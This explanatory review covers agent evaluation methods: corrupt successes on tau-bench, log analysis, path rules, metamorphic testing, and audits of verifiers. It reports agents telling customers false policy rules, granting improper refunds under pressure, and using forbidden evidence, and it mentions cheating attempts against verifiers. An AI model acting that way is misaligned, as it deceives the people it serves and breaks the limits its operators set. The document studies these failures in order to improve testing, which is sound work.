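- Did it answer the customer's questions?

A run passed this stricter test only if it passed the benchmark's own verifier and all six answers were yes.

| Model and tasks | Success rate | Success rate with the six checks | Share of successes that were corrupt |
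|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, retail | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3, retail | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

Mistral's model did better than Kimi on retail tasks by the original measure and worse by the stricter one. The share of tasks that a model passed in all four attempts fell to between 2% and 24%.

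Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline runs that GPT-5 had marked as corrupt successes and confirmed between 93.8% and 95.2% of them, depending on the model. Some of the false alarms came from differences in wording, such as "forfeited" for "non-refundable". This check doesn't measure how many violations GPT-5 missed. GPT-5 also judged its own runs, which might have raised its score.

The name "corrupt success" makes many of these runs sound worse than they were. False statements about the policy or the data made up 65% of the violations in Kimi's airline successes, 55% in Mistral's and 35% in GPT-5's. Actions that broke the policy made up 24% to 35%. The test counts a misquoted rule the same as an unauthorised action, and Cao and colleagues suggest weighting violations by risk in future. Still, a customer who is told a false rule may give up a refund she was entitled to, and a database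 comparison won't detect that.

### What the logs of failed runs add

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that pass rates also hide harmful actions. In one example, a coding agent that fails because of a small syntax error gets the same score as one that fails because it deletes a whole branch of a project.

One study evaluated 13 models on τ-bench's airline tasks. In 13 of these tasks, the simulated customer pushes the agent to break the airline's rules. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo passed a similar share of tasks in all five attempts, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in and grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade. An airline would want to know this before choosing a model. But an improper refund normally changes the database, so a detailed state diff would show much of the difference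 without any rules about the path.

When Kirgis and colleagues read the logs, they also found errors in 25 of the benchmark's 50 airline tasks. Without those tasks, the average share of tasks that models passed in all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. This is a good reason to read logs, but it concerns mistakes in the verifier rather than steps that a user would object to.

They also respond to the objection that only outcomes matter. They argue that a benchmark is supposed to predict how an agent will behave later, so a dangerous step matters even if it did no harm this time. This is right about prediction, but it doesn't follow that the run should fail. If an agent fixes a bug by copying the fix from a later version of the project, the user may be happy with the result, but the run is weak evidence that the agent can fix a bug nobody has fixed before.

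### Answers from evidence the agent wasn't allowed to use

When the task is to answer a question, the final state may be the same whatever the agent does. In that case, an evaluator can check little besides the answer and the path. *GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) calls an answer "state-invalid correct" if it is true but the agent couldn't have reached it from permitted evidence.

For example, a user asks whether Morgan could have known on 5 March that the customer Acme was likely to leave, based only on what Morgan had access to. An agent may answer "yes" because a report from 12 March names Acme as a risk. That answer may be true, but Morgan couldn't have relied on the report because it didn't exist on 5 March.

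GroundEval checks the agent's recorded searches against a *contract*, which sets out what evidence is in scope, which dates apply and where the agent has to look. The contract doesn't prescribe a sequence of steps. A program computes the score without a judge model and multiplies it by (1 − v)², where v is the share of tool calls that break a rule, so an agent that breaks a rule in half of its calls keeps a quarter of its score.

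Flynt tested one model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on 96 questions about a simulated company. In one case, the agent said that a page didn't exist, without opening the page that would have proved it wrong. Two other models, which saw only the question and the agent's response, scored the response 0.9 and 0.85, while GroundEval scored it 0.

The example is a good argument against judges that can't see the evidence, but it doesn't show that the path matters, because the answer was wrong anyway. The same is true of Flynt's other two detailed cases. On questions about what a person could have known, the violation rate was 12.4%, so agents do use forbidden evidence, but it is unclear how often they reach a correct answer that way.

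### Which rules about the path are legitimate

The best objection to all of these methods is that a rule about the path can require the task author's preferred method. The author solves the task one way, writes down the steps that seem important, and then fails agents that solve it another way. Cao and colleagues found τ-bench tasks that left out legitimate alternatives, so task authors make this mistake even when they check only the outcome, and they have many more opportunities to make it when they check the steps.

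A reasonable test is that every rule about the path must follow from the instruction, a policy that applies to the task, or someone's rights. A rule should be removed if the only reason for it is that the reference solution followed it.

| Rule | Where it comes from | Legitimate? |
|---|---|---|
| Record an identity check before changing an account | The company's policy | Yes |
| Don't email invoices to an outside address | The user's right to confidentiality | Yes |
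| Don't use reports from after 5 March | The question | Yes |
| Find the phone number with `search_contacts` | The author's solution | No |
| Send the message in Chats, not in Messages | The instruction, if it names the app | Only if it does |
| Open each of a list of documents before saying that a page doesn't exist | The author's idea of a thorough search | No, if a complete index would settle the question |

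Run H fails this test because the agent emailed the invoices without the user's agreement, not because of its method. Archiving the invoices didn't require sending them to anyone, and the agent would fail whether or not it deleted the email afterwards.

Whether an agent should fail for deleting a customer record and then restoring it depends on the setting. In a live shop, a rule against the deletion is legitimate because customers are entitled to use their accounts and a policy may forbid deleting records without approval. In a private copy of the database that nobody else uses, deleting and restoring the record harms no one, so failing the run only punishes the agent for correcting itself.

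Rights are the hardest of the three to apply, because an author can describe almost any preference as a right. Naming the person who holds the right and what they would lose can help. In run H, the user loses control over who sees the invoices. When an agent doesn't call `search_contacts`, no one can be named who loses a right.

The agent also needs a fair chance to know the rule. A grader should not fail an agent for breaking a policy it never received, or for a sequence in which the policy expressly allows each step, as in the airline upgrade case. Users' rights need less explanation to the agent, which should know without being told that it may not send a user's invoices to strangers.

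Steps that break no legitimate rule can still be worth reporting, because they can help someone choose between two agents with the same pass rate. For example, an evaluator can note that an agent took 40 steps where 10 would have done, or that it nearly lost a record, without changing the verdict.

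## Comparing runs of an original and a modified task

Developers often want to know whether an agent's result stays the same after a change that shouldn't affect it, such as a politer instruction or an extra file in a folder. They may also want to test an agent on thousands of such variations without writing a verifier for each one. In both cases they have to compare two runs with slightly different inputs, so they need a rule for what the second result should be, given the first.

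### Checking a relation instead of an answer

Software testers call this *metamorphic testing*. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) proposed it for programs whose answers are hard to check. One example is a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. In a large network, it is hard to confirm that no shorter route exists. But if every connection works in both directions, the shortest distance from x to y must equal the shortest distance from y to x, so a program that returns two different distances has a fault, even if the tester doesn't know the correct distance. Only the distances have to match, because two routes can be equally short.

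Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write a metamorphic relation as an implication:

Rᵢ(x1, x2) ⇒ Rₒ(f(x1), f(x2))

If Rᵢ holds between the inputs x1 and x2, then Rₒ must hold between the results f(x1) and f(x2). For an agent, the input is the instruction together with the initial state, and the result is the final state.

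Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, stress that such a relation is a necessary condition for correctness. It isn't sufficient, since a route program that always returns 0 would pass the test above. Cho and colleagues found that in about 27% of some 561,000 tests of language models on text tasks, the relation held even though the model's original answer was wrong.

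### Six relations between results

In *Metamorphic Testing of RESTful Web APIs*, Segura, Parejo and colleagues catalogued output relations for web services, which let one program read or change data that another program holds. In one test, a search for "redhouse" on the music service Spotify found 21 albums when the page size was 20 results and 27 when it was 50. The page size shouldn't affect how many albums match, so the service had a bug.

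The same relations can describe agents' results:

| Relation | Meaning | Example for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Equality | Same items in the same order | Two wordings of "sort this playlist by artist, then title" |
| Equivalence | Same items in any order | Two wordings of "archive the March invoices" |
| Subset | One result contains only items from the other | Archiving only Alder's March invoices moves some of the files that the full task moves |
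| Disjoint | No items in common | Archiving the March invoices and archiving the April ones move different files |
| Complete | Several results together equal another result | Archiving Alder's and Birch's March invoices separately moves the same files as the full task |
| Difference | The results differ only in a stated set of items | Two orders that differ only in the delivery address |

Equality, equivalence and difference suit full final states, while "subset", "disjoint" and "complete" work better on the changes listed in state diffs. For example, two full states of the same computer are never disjoint, because they share thousands of files the agent had no reason to touch.

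The tests that Segura and colleagues wrote for Spotify and YouTube follow a similar pattern. Of their 60 relations, 20 concerned operations that create or change something, of which 16 were difference relations and four were equality relations. All the subset, disjoint and complete relations concerned searches. One difference relation involved uploading a ten-minute video and then a two-minute version with a new description. YouTube returns about 180 properties for each upload, and only the description, duration and file size should differ. The researchers ignored values that are new every time, such as the video's identifier. For an agent's database, renaming these values one-to-one is safer than ignoring them because it keeps the links between records.

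A relation of this kind cannot reveal a fault that affects both runs equally. The researchers also planted 317 faults in four smaller web services, and their tests missed 15. Eight of the missed faults changed how a service generated random identifiers, which altered both results in the same way.

### ReliabilityBench

Gupta applied metamorphic testing to agents in *ReliabilityBench*. Each test pairs a change to the instruction, φ, with the expected relation between the two final states, ψ. The 20 tasks cover scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. Light changes replace words with synonyms, write dates differently or reorder the user's requirements. Medium changes also add irrelevant details, paraphrase the instruction or include a correction partway through.

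The experiments consist of 1,280 runs, or "episodes", of which 960 compared the different wordings and 320 compared types of tool failure. Gemini 2.0 Flash's success rate fell from 96.9% with the original wording to 88.1% with medium changes, and GPT-4o's fell from 95.0% to 88.8%.

These falls are based on only 20 tasks. Each task was run eight times, with two agent designs, two rates of simulated tool failure and two trials per setting, so each percentage covers 160 runs. Gemini's successes fell from 155 to 141, and two tasks could explain the whole drop if rewording made them impossible to follow. Two trials are also too few to measure consistency well, because an agent that succeeds 70% of the time will pass both in 49% of cases and look perfectly reliable.

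Both models were already old when the benchmark appeared. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* reports newer results from 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, with five paraphrases of each task. Sensitivity to rewording still varied substantially between models, although the latest ones generally did somewhat better. To score this sensitivity, the study divides the success rate on paraphrases by the original success rate and caps the result at 1. That ratio can hide large changes in which tasks an agent passes. An agent that passed only tasks 1 to 10 in the original wording and only tasks 11 to 20 in the new one would get a perfect score.

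### Why matching verdicts are not enough

The definition of ψ in *ReliabilityBench* allows any relation between final states. For most tests, however, Gupta requires only that the verifier V returns the same verdict on both:

V(s0, sT) = V(s0, sT′)

Here sT and sT′ are the final states of the original and modified runs. This is the coarsest safe relation, which ignores every difference between two runs with the same verdict.

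One of the benchmark's tasks shows what the relation can miss. The agent is told to book the cheapest flight from London to Paris for Bob. Flight AA-500 costs 300 and BA-200 costs 500. The verifier checks that AA-500 has a confirmed reservation in Bob's name. If the agent books only AA-500 after the original instruction but both flights after the reworded one, both runs pass and the relation holds, although Bob has paid for an extra ticket. The relation also holds if the agent books only BA-200 in one run and nothing in the other, because both runs fail, even though Bob ends up with an expensive ticket in one case and no ticket in the other.

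Comparing verdicts also requires a verifier, and the main advantage of metamorphic testing is that it works without one. A developer who has a reliable verifier for both versions can simply report two success rates.

A stronger test requires the final states to be equivalent:

sT ~ sT′

If the relation ignores confirmation numbers but distinguishes flights, this test catches both changes in Bob's bookings. It needs no verifier, so a developer can apply it to thousands of rewordings.

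When a task has several acceptable outcomes, such as the two flights under $300, the stronger test also flags a switch from one to the other. Cho and colleagues ran into this problem with questions such as how Charles I and Charles II were related, for which "son" and "successor" are both valid answers. When they checked a sample of violations by hand, 62% were real faults. A violation therefore shows that the outcome changed, but someone still has to decide whether the change was an error.

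### When the initial states differ

So far, only the instruction has changed. If the initial state changes too, even two perfect runs may end in different states, so the expected result has to account for this.

Suppose that someone renames `alder-0305.pdf` to `scan-17.pdf` before the agent starts the invoice task. A correct run now leaves `scan-17.pdf` in the archive. If r is the function that replaces the old name with the new one, the relation is:

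if s0′ = r(s0), then sT′ ~ r(sT)

Renaming the file and then running the agent should give the same result as running the agent and then renaming the file. Comparing sT′ directly with run A's final state would reject the correct run, because the archive contains a different file name. It would also accept a run in which the agent changed the name back to `alder-0305.pdf`, although nobody asked it to rename anything.

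The translation has to cover every place where the name appears, including the instruction if it mentions `alder-0305.pdf` and any summary that lists the source of each total. It also has to give different files different paths.

Adding an unrelated file calls for a different comparison. Suppose `inbox` also contains `photo.jpg`. The full states now differ from the start, and they should still differ at the end, because the agent has no reason to touch the photo. A direct comparison with A's final state would reject the correct run and accept one in which the agent deleted the photo. The evaluator should compare the state diffs instead:

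Δ(s0′, sT′) ~ Δ(s0, sT)

A correct run has the same diff as A, with three files deleted from the inbox, three added to the archive and one new summary. If the agent deletes the photo, the diff contains a fourth deletion and the relation fails.

A single formula covers both cases:

Δ(s0′, sT′) ~ ψ(Δ(s0, sT))

Here ψ turns the original run's diff into the diff that the modified run should have. For the invoice task, with run A as the original, it works like this:

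| Change before the modified run | What ψ does to A's diff | Files deleted | Files added |
|---|---|---|---|
| The instruction has a new wording | Nothing | 3 | 4 |
| `alder-0305.pdf` becomes `scan-17.pdf` | Replaces the name | 3 | 4 |
| `photo.jpg` is in the inbox | Nothing | 3 | 4 |
| `alder-0305.pdf` is already in the archive folder | Removes that file's deletion and addition | 2 | 3 |
| The inbox has a March invoice from Cedar for €50 | Adds the invoice's move and a row (Cedar, 50.00) in the summary | 4 | 5 |

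The fourth row is an exception to the advice about comparing diffs. A correct run ends in the same final state as A, but the agent has less work to do, so its diff won't match A's unless ψ corrects for this. When the change only gives the agent a head start, comparing the final states directly is simpler.

In the last row, the new file is part of the task. To write this ψ, the evaluator has to know that the Cedar invoice belongs in the archive and the summary. This takes almost as much understanding of the task as writing a verifier. Metamorphic testing saves the most work when the change is irrelevant or has a simple, predictable effect. For example, if the task is to raise every price by 5%, doubling the initial prices should double the final ones.

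An evaluator also has to check that an "unrelated" change really is unrelated. Renaming `alder-0305.pdf` to `alder-0405.pdf` makes a March invoice look like an April one. The agent should still archive it, because the invoice itself is dated March, but the test now measures whether the agent opens the files or relies on their names.

If an agent deletes the April invoice in both the original and the modified run, the relation holds for every row of the table, so comparing the runs does not reveal the mistake. An evaluator who has a verifier should therefore also judge each run separately.

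### How often an agent agrees with itself

Agents behave partly at random, so two runs can differ even if nothing about the task has changed. Suppose two flights meet a user's request, and an agent books flight A in 70% of runs and flight B in 30%. The chance that two independent runs agree is the chance that both book A plus the chance that both book B:

0.7² + 0.3² = 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58

When the agent runs the same task twice, the two outcomes match in only 58% of pairs. A tester who runs the original and the reworded task once each, and attributes any difference in outcome to the wording, will report an effect 42% of the time even if the wording has none.

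Repeating a failed comparison rules out only some chance failures. When a relation failed, Segura and colleagues ran the same test again and recorded the failure only if it happened twice. This is sensible for a web service whose data might have changed between two searches. But for the agent that chooses between two flights, about 18% of comparisons (0.42²) would still fail twice by chance.

An agent's results can still vary between runs after developers try to remove randomness from the model. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, tried this with three smaller models on OSWorld's desktop tasks. With its most predictable settings, OpenCUA passed 25.9% of runs but passed 18.0% of tasks in all three runs. For Qwen, the same settings lowered the share of tasks passed in all three runs from 22.2% to 16.6%.

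A better solution is to measure how much the agent's results vary when the task stays the same, and use that as a baseline. *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (de Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues, 2026) includes an "identity" change, which leaves the problem unchanged, alongside paraphrases and other rewordings. It compares written answers for similarity, but the same control works for final states.

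Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues used such a baseline to test whether cosmetic changes to the desktop affect agents. In the unchanged environment, Kimi 2.5 passed 50.8% of runs, but it passed only 35.7% of tasks in all three runs. When two of the three runs had cosmetic changes, it passed 35.5% of tasks in all three. Without the baseline, a tester might have blamed the cosmetic changes for inconsistency that also occurred without them. The changes did seem to affect Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose share of tasks passed in all three runs fell from 61.2% to 55.7%.

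To test whether a fall like this could be chance, the researchers used McNemar's test, which looks only at tasks whose status changed:

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

Here b is the number of tasks that the agent passed every time after the change but not before it, and c is the number that it passed every time before the change but not after it. For Claude, c exceeded b by 20, which was statistically significant. But the test uses only pass/fail verdicts, so it can't detect when an agent switches from one acceptable flight to another.

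### Comparing the distribution of outcomes

To detect such a switch, an evaluator can run both versions many times, sort the final states into equivalence classes and compare how often each class occurs. When the initial states differ, the evaluator first translates the original results with ψ.

Measuring only how often an original run agrees with a modified one can mislead. Suppose the agent books flight A in 70% of original runs and flight B in the other 30%, but always books flight A after a rewording. An original run and a modified run then agree 70% of the time, while two original runs agree only 58% of the time, even though the rewording clearly changed the agent's behaviour.

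Comparing the shares directly avoids this problem. If p_c is the share of original runs in class c and q_c is the share of modified runs, a simple measure of the distance between the two distributions is:

D = ½ Σ |p_c − q_c|

D is the share of runs that would have to move to another class for the distributions to match. For the agent that now always books flight A, D is ½ × (0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3.

With a limited number of runs, some distance will appear by chance. Suppose the agent books flight A in 14 of 20 original runs and 8 of 20 modified ones, so D is again 0.3. The evaluator can pool all 40 runs, split them at random into two groups of 20, and repeat this many times to see how often D is at least 0.3. That happens in about 11% of splits, which is weak evidence of an effect. With 40 runs of each version and the same shares, it would happen in about 1%.

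Finer classes demand more runs because each class contains fewer of them. If a modification has no effect and there are K equally common classes, the average distance between two sets of n runs is roughly:

√((K − 1) / (πn))

With 20 runs of each version, the average distance due to chance alone is about 0.13 for two classes and about 0.38 for ten. With ten classes, chance therefore typically produces a larger distance than the real shift from 70% to 100% in the flight example. Reducing the ten-class average to 0.13 takes about 180 runs of each version, or 7,200 runs for a benchmark of 20 tasks. If the classes distinguish timestamps, every run is in its own class, and D is 1 regardless of the number of runs.

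The evaluator should therefore choose the coarsest classes that still separate the outcomes people care about. For the flight task, these might be flight A, flight B, more than one booking and no booking. The evaluator should fix the classes before looking at the results, because trying enough groupings will eventually produce one that shows a difference by chance.

*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) runs each task five times and excludes runs that failed because of the test equipment, such as those with exhausted credit or a dead sandbox (the isolated environment in which the agent works). This keeps equipment faults out of the agent's score. But an evaluator who compares two versions of a task should also report how many runs of each version were excluded, since the modification itself might have caused the failures.

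Comparing distributions can miss rare damage. If a rewording makes an agent delete the April invoice in 5% of runs, there is a 36% chance that 20 runs will include no such deletion. One deletion in 20 runs is also too few to show a statistically significant difference between the versions. A run that deletes the invoice should still count as a failure, because the user has lost an invoice.

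## Testing whether the definition is too strict or too loose

A task author can choose a sensible definition of success and still write a verifier that gives wrong verdicts. The author may overlook a valid solution, leave out a check, or make a programming mistake. To find these errors, it is better to run the verifier on final states whose correct verdict is already known and count its mistakes, because rereading the code won't reliably reveal them.

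### Cases with known verdicts

The test cases should include the reference solution, the untouched initial state, some valid variants and some near misses. The reference and the variants should pass. The near misses should fail, and so should the untouched state, unless the right response is to change nothing.

In the invoice example, A is the reference, B, C, D and G are valid variants, and E, F and H are near misses. An author can also produce cases mechanically. When a reference solution is a list of tool calls, Zhang and colleagues make a near miss by removing one call or changing one argument to a neighbouring value. They make a valid variant by adding a harmless call, such as an extra lookup. When the solution is a script that produces files, they make near misses by cutting the script short or damaging one of its output files, for example by multiplying the first number by 1.1, deleting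 a record or replacing `>=` with `>`.

The task author should write down the expected verdict before running the verifier, because it is tempting to agree with whatever the verifier returns. In *EngiWorld* (Gao, Qu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 1,301 tasks in engineering software, task authors labeled the alternative and defective solutions in advance, and a second person reviewed the labels without relying on the verifier's output.

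Their verifiers accepted all 85 alternative solutions, of which 80 used a different simulation program and five were different lightweight designs for a part. If the verifiers wrongly rejected 3.5% of such alternatives, they would accept all 85 only about 5% of the time, so the true rate is probably lower. The verifiers also rejected all 42 defective submissions, but this test was much easier. Half of the submissions were empty, and the other half reported results without delivering any files. A verifier that checked only whether the right files existed could have rejected all 42, so the test is little evidence of whether these verifiers would reject a bridge model with one wrong load.

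When a verdict differs from the expected one, a person has to decide whether the verifier or the test case is wrong. The author should also run each case several times, because verdicts can change between runs. Zhang and colleagues ran each case three times on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, and dropped two tasks whose verdicts changed.

### Deleting one check at a time

Good results on a set of cases mean little if the cases don't exercise every part of the verifier. *Mutation testing*, which dates from the 1970s, tests whether they do. The author deletes or alters one check in the verifier and runs all the cases again. If no verdict changes, none of the cases depends on that check, and it could be wrong without anyone noticing.

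The program for the invoice task had four checks, on the archive, the inbox, the summary and the sent email. The table shows how some incorrect runs fare on each:

| Case | Archive | Inbox | Summary | Email |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing done | Fails | Fails | Fails | Holds |
| E, invoices copied | Holds | Fails | Holds | Holds |
| F, April invoice deleted | Holds | Fails | Holds | Holds |
| H, invoices emailed to an outside address | Holds | Holds | Holds | Fails |
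| March invoices deleted instead of moved | Fails | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Birch's total written as 301.50 | Holds | Holds | Fails | Holds |

An incorrect run exposes a deleted check only if it fails that check and no other. Deleting the inbox check lets E and F pass, and deleting the email check lets H pass. But if the author had only the eight original runs and the untouched folder, deleting the archive check or the summary check would change no results, so half of the verifier would be untested. The last two cases in the table test those two checks.

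Mutation testing can't reveal a check that was never written, because there is nothing to delete. If run D's log file contained the password for the email program, the run would still pass all four checks. Only a near miss written to test for a leaked password would expose the omission.

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) used mutation testing in *VerifierBench*. They made 1,410 altered verifiers for 222 tasks, and the tasks' test suites exposed every change. When a second check hid the effect of the altered one, as with the untouched folder in the table, they could disable the second check in both the original and altered verifiers and compare them again.

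Their test suites also had to expose three useless verifiers: one that always passes, one that always fails, and one that passes only the exact reference. The last is easy to overlook. Unless a test suite includes valid variants of the reference, it can't distinguish that verifier from a good one.

This screening removed 45 of the 267 tasks that Yin and colleagues started with, including all 37 from Terminal-Bench. For 35 of those, the program that read the test results counted skipped tests as passes.

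### How wrong verdicts change a score

Let p be the share of runs that are correct, a the share of correct runs that the verifier accepts, and b the share of incorrect runs that it accepts. The success rate it reports is

reported rate = p × a + (1 − p) × b

Suppose 60% of an agent's runs are correct, and the verifier accepts 85% of correct runs and 5% of incorrect ones:

0.60 × 0.85 + 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.51 + 0.02 = 0.53

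The agent scores 53%, which is seven points too low. The same verifier scores weak agents too high. An agent with 5% correct runs scores 9%, and the score is accurate only for an agent that is correct in exactly 25% of its runs. Differences between agents also shrink to a − b, or 80%, of their true size.

If the author has measured a and b, the formula can be turned round to estimate the true rate:

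p = (reported rate − b) / (a − b)

This correction assumes that the verifier's error rates are the same for every agent. Suppose a second agent is correct in 70% of its runs but often files things in an unexpected way, as run G did, so the verifier accepts only 70% of its correct runs. It scores 50.5% and ranks below the agent that is correct in 60% of its runs. False rejections can therefore reverse a ranking when they depend on an agent's habits.

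### What hand-written verifiers let through

Zhang and colleagues used altered reference solutions to audit the official verifiers of several benchmarks. Their audit of τ²-bench covered 146 airline and banking tasks:

| Result | Tasks |
|---|---|
| The verifier judged every case correctly | 89 |
| It rejected doing nothing but accepted at least one near miss | 33 |
| Doing nothing passed the database comparison | 24 |

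On the 33 tasks where the verifiers accepted at least one near miss, they caught an average of 53% of the near misses. The rest passed even though the agent had skipped a required step or gotten one argument slightly wrong. Comparing whole databases can miss these errors when the altered step doesn't change the database, as with a skipped lookup.

The other 24 tasks are all from the airline, and their reference solutions leave the database unchanged. An agent that does nothing also leaves it unchanged. On 23 of these tasks the verifier checks only the database, so an agent that never replies to the customer gets full marks.

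No τ²-bench verifier rejected a valid variant, but this is limited evidence that the verifiers aren't too strict, because the variants added something harmless, such as an extra lookup, that would hardly affect a database comparison. A harder test would make two correct bookings in the opposite order, which swaps their identifiers, or upgrade the customer before changing a flight.

Zhang and colleagues dropped 33 of 66 Terminal-Bench tasks because they couldn't get the reference solution to pass in their own set-up. For the other 33, they made 133 altered versions of the reference result. The official tests rejected 89 and accepted 44. When the researchers examined the 44 accepted versions, they found that 34 still met every requirement of the task. In 15 of those, the alteration had no effect because it only removed something like a line that prints a message. The other ten broke a requirement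 that the tests didn't check. Automatically labelling every altered version as wrong would therefore have produced a count of 44 false acceptances instead of ten.

The same problem arose with DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks. The reference solution still earned full marks on 36 of 106 tasks with one block of changes removed. With a single line removed, it earned full marks on 50, but on at least 18 of those the line was a comment or documentation, so Zhang and colleagues reported only the first figure.

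They also audited 82 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional work. One language model read each verifier's code and wrote a total of 723 reports of suspected defects. A second model tried to refute the reports, and 158 survived. Of these, 91 described a verifier that was too loose, 29 described one that was too strict, and most of the rest described missing checks or crashes. One loose verifier compared five totals after a data import but never checked which customer each transaction belonged to, so a submission that assigned every transaction to "unknown customer" got full marks. One strict verifier gave zero to submissions that used the standard syntax of a widely used job scheduler.

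Most of the 158 reports are based on reading code. The researchers could run counterexamples for 70 reports. These runs confirmed 36 reports and refuted two. Most of the others were inconclusive because the reference solution didn't get full marks in the researchers' set-up.

### Verifiers that models write

When models write the verifiers, by contrast, the errors mostly come from being too strict. Zhang and colleagues built a verifier generator called Veritas. On Terminal-Bench, its verifiers rejected 97% of untouched environments and 89% of the altered results that the official tests rejected, but they accepted only 45% of the reference solutions.

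VerifierBench measures this more broadly. A model receives a task's instruction and environment, but no reference solution, and writes a verifier. Yin and colleagues then run the verifier on hidden cases, with 4,993 cases across 222 tasks. The 1,566 valid cases include solutions with different formatting and different routes to the goal, and the 3,427 invalid cases include 798 attempts to cheat the verifier. Depending on which of the 19 models wrote them, the verifiers accepted 21.1% to 70.2% of valid solutions and rejected 79.2% to 96.3% of invalid ones.

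The averages over the 19 models differ greatly by type of task:

| What the verifier checks | Tasks | Valid solutions accepted | Invalid solutions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 95 | 79.2% | 85.8% |
| The resulting state | 80 | 27.7% | 85.2% |
| Changes to program code | 47 | 40.2% | 90.6% |

Every model's verifiers accepted fewer than half of the valid solutions on state tasks. Part of the reason may be that most of these verifiers received a record of the agent's actions and had to replay it to find the resulting state. Balanced accuracy was about 56% here, compared with above 90% in AgentProofBench, where programs could directly read the state before and after a run. The tasks and models differ, so this isn't a clean comparison, but it suggests giving verifiers snapshots of the state instead of making them reconstruct it.

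The high rejection rates are also weaker evidence of accuracy than they look, because a verifier that rejects everything catches every invalid solution. Among nine models that Yin and colleagues examined in detail, verifiers that rejected every case for their task produced between 87.9% and 96.0% of all false rejections.

GPT-6 Astra wrote a set of 222 verifiers that accepted 64.0% of valid solutions and rejected 95.0% of invalid ones. These overall rates make the set look far too strict, mainly because 75 of the verifiers rejected everything. The other 147 accepted about 97% of valid solutions and rejected about 92% of invalid ones, and most of them were slightly too loose.

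In the same set, 123 verifiers accepted all the valid cases, 23 accepted some and 76 accepted none. Running each verifier on just the reference solution would have exposed the 76, which are most of the faulty ones, but finding all of the 23 requires valid variants.

In one banking task from τ²-bench, an agent has to submit a customer's application for a card and record why she wanted to close her account. GPT-6 Astra wrote a verifier that used a list of permitted tools to catch unrelated changes. The list left out a tool that looks up the customer's past disputes without changing anything. All nine valid solutions used that tool, so the verifier rejected them all for an "unrelated or unsupported mutation".

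The model had tested its verifier on its own sample solution, which didn't use the lookup. The test failed anyway, because the model had used up its allowance for running code. It then submitted the verifier without seeing a correct solution pass.

In another case, a verifier passed its tests even though it was too strict. It checked a repair to Django, a web framework, and rejected any change to a file named `__init__.py`, although the task allowed such changes and all four valid solutions made one. The model's own test solution passed because it edited a different file. Yin and colleagues call this *confirmatory self-testing*, because the tests use only solutions that the verifier's assumptions already allow. They suggest tracing each of the verifier's conditions back to the task and then testing a solution that differs in something the task leaves open.

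These cases were chosen to explain failures, so they don't show how common each mistake is. VerifierBench and Veritas also share three authors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate teams would be.

### Correct runs among recorded failures

Constructed cases show what a verifier can get wrong, but not how often it errs on real agents' runs. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had recorded as failures. Two language models reviewed every run, including its screenshots. Two groups of people independently reviewed 104 of the runs, including all those on which the models disagreed.

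Of the 150 runs, 16 (10.7%) were judged to have completed the task. Another seven failed because the task itself was broken, for example when a website showed a test to block automated visitors.

| Benchmark | Recorded failures examined | False rejections | Broken tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 (14.0%) | 2 |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 (21.7%) | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 (13.0%) | 0 |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 |
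| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 |

In one WebArena task, an agent correctly listed the five posts that recommended a single book, but the verifier marked the answer as a failure. On OSWorld, the verifiers missed valid alternative solutions.

The samples for individual benchmarks are small. WebArena's figure is compatible with a true rate of about 10% to 42%, and WorkArena's figure of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%. A verifier that rarely rejects correct outcomes can still accept wrong ones. WorkArena had the lowest rate of false rejection, but Abrich found that its form verifier can miss unwanted changes to other fields.

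The 10.7% is a share of recorded failures, not of correct runs, so it depends on how often the agent succeeds. With the verifier that accepts 85% of correct runs and 5% of incorrect ones, 19% of recorded failures are false rejections if the agent is correct 60% of the time, but only 4% are if it is correct 20% of the time. The verifier rejects 15% of correct runs in both cases. An audit of a weak agent's failures can therefore understate how strict the verifier is.

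Reviewers need good evidence to find false rejections. When Dong and colleagues removed the screenshots, one model found 8 instead of 14, and the other found 6 instead of 10.

### Which way verifiers err

On this evidence, model-written verifiers are mostly too strict, but the findings on hand-written verifiers are mixed. Zhang and colleagues found them mostly too loose, whereas Dong and colleagues found many correct runs that such verifiers had marked as failures.

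A third study also found verifiers that were too strict. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*, built 23 tasks in which agents repair old software or write engineering programs from a specification. They recorded 28 defects in their own verifiers, of which 24 rejected correct work and two accepted incorrect work. They had at first blamed the model in all but one case.

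The way each study found its cases explains much of the disagreement:

| Study | What it examined | Errors it was likely to find |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Altered versions of reference solutions | Mostly false acceptances, because few of the valid variants were demanding |
| Dong and colleagues | Recorded failures only | Only false rejections |
| Liu and colleagues | Problems noticed while building and auditing a benchmark | Mostly false rejections, because a good model's failure attracts attention |

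Dong and colleagues sampled no passes, so they couldn't have found any false acceptances. Zhang and colleagues could have missed some false rejections on Terminal-Bench. When a task's reference solution failed, they attributed the failure to their own set-up and excluded the task, so they would also have excluded any task whose official verifier wrongly rejected the reference solution.

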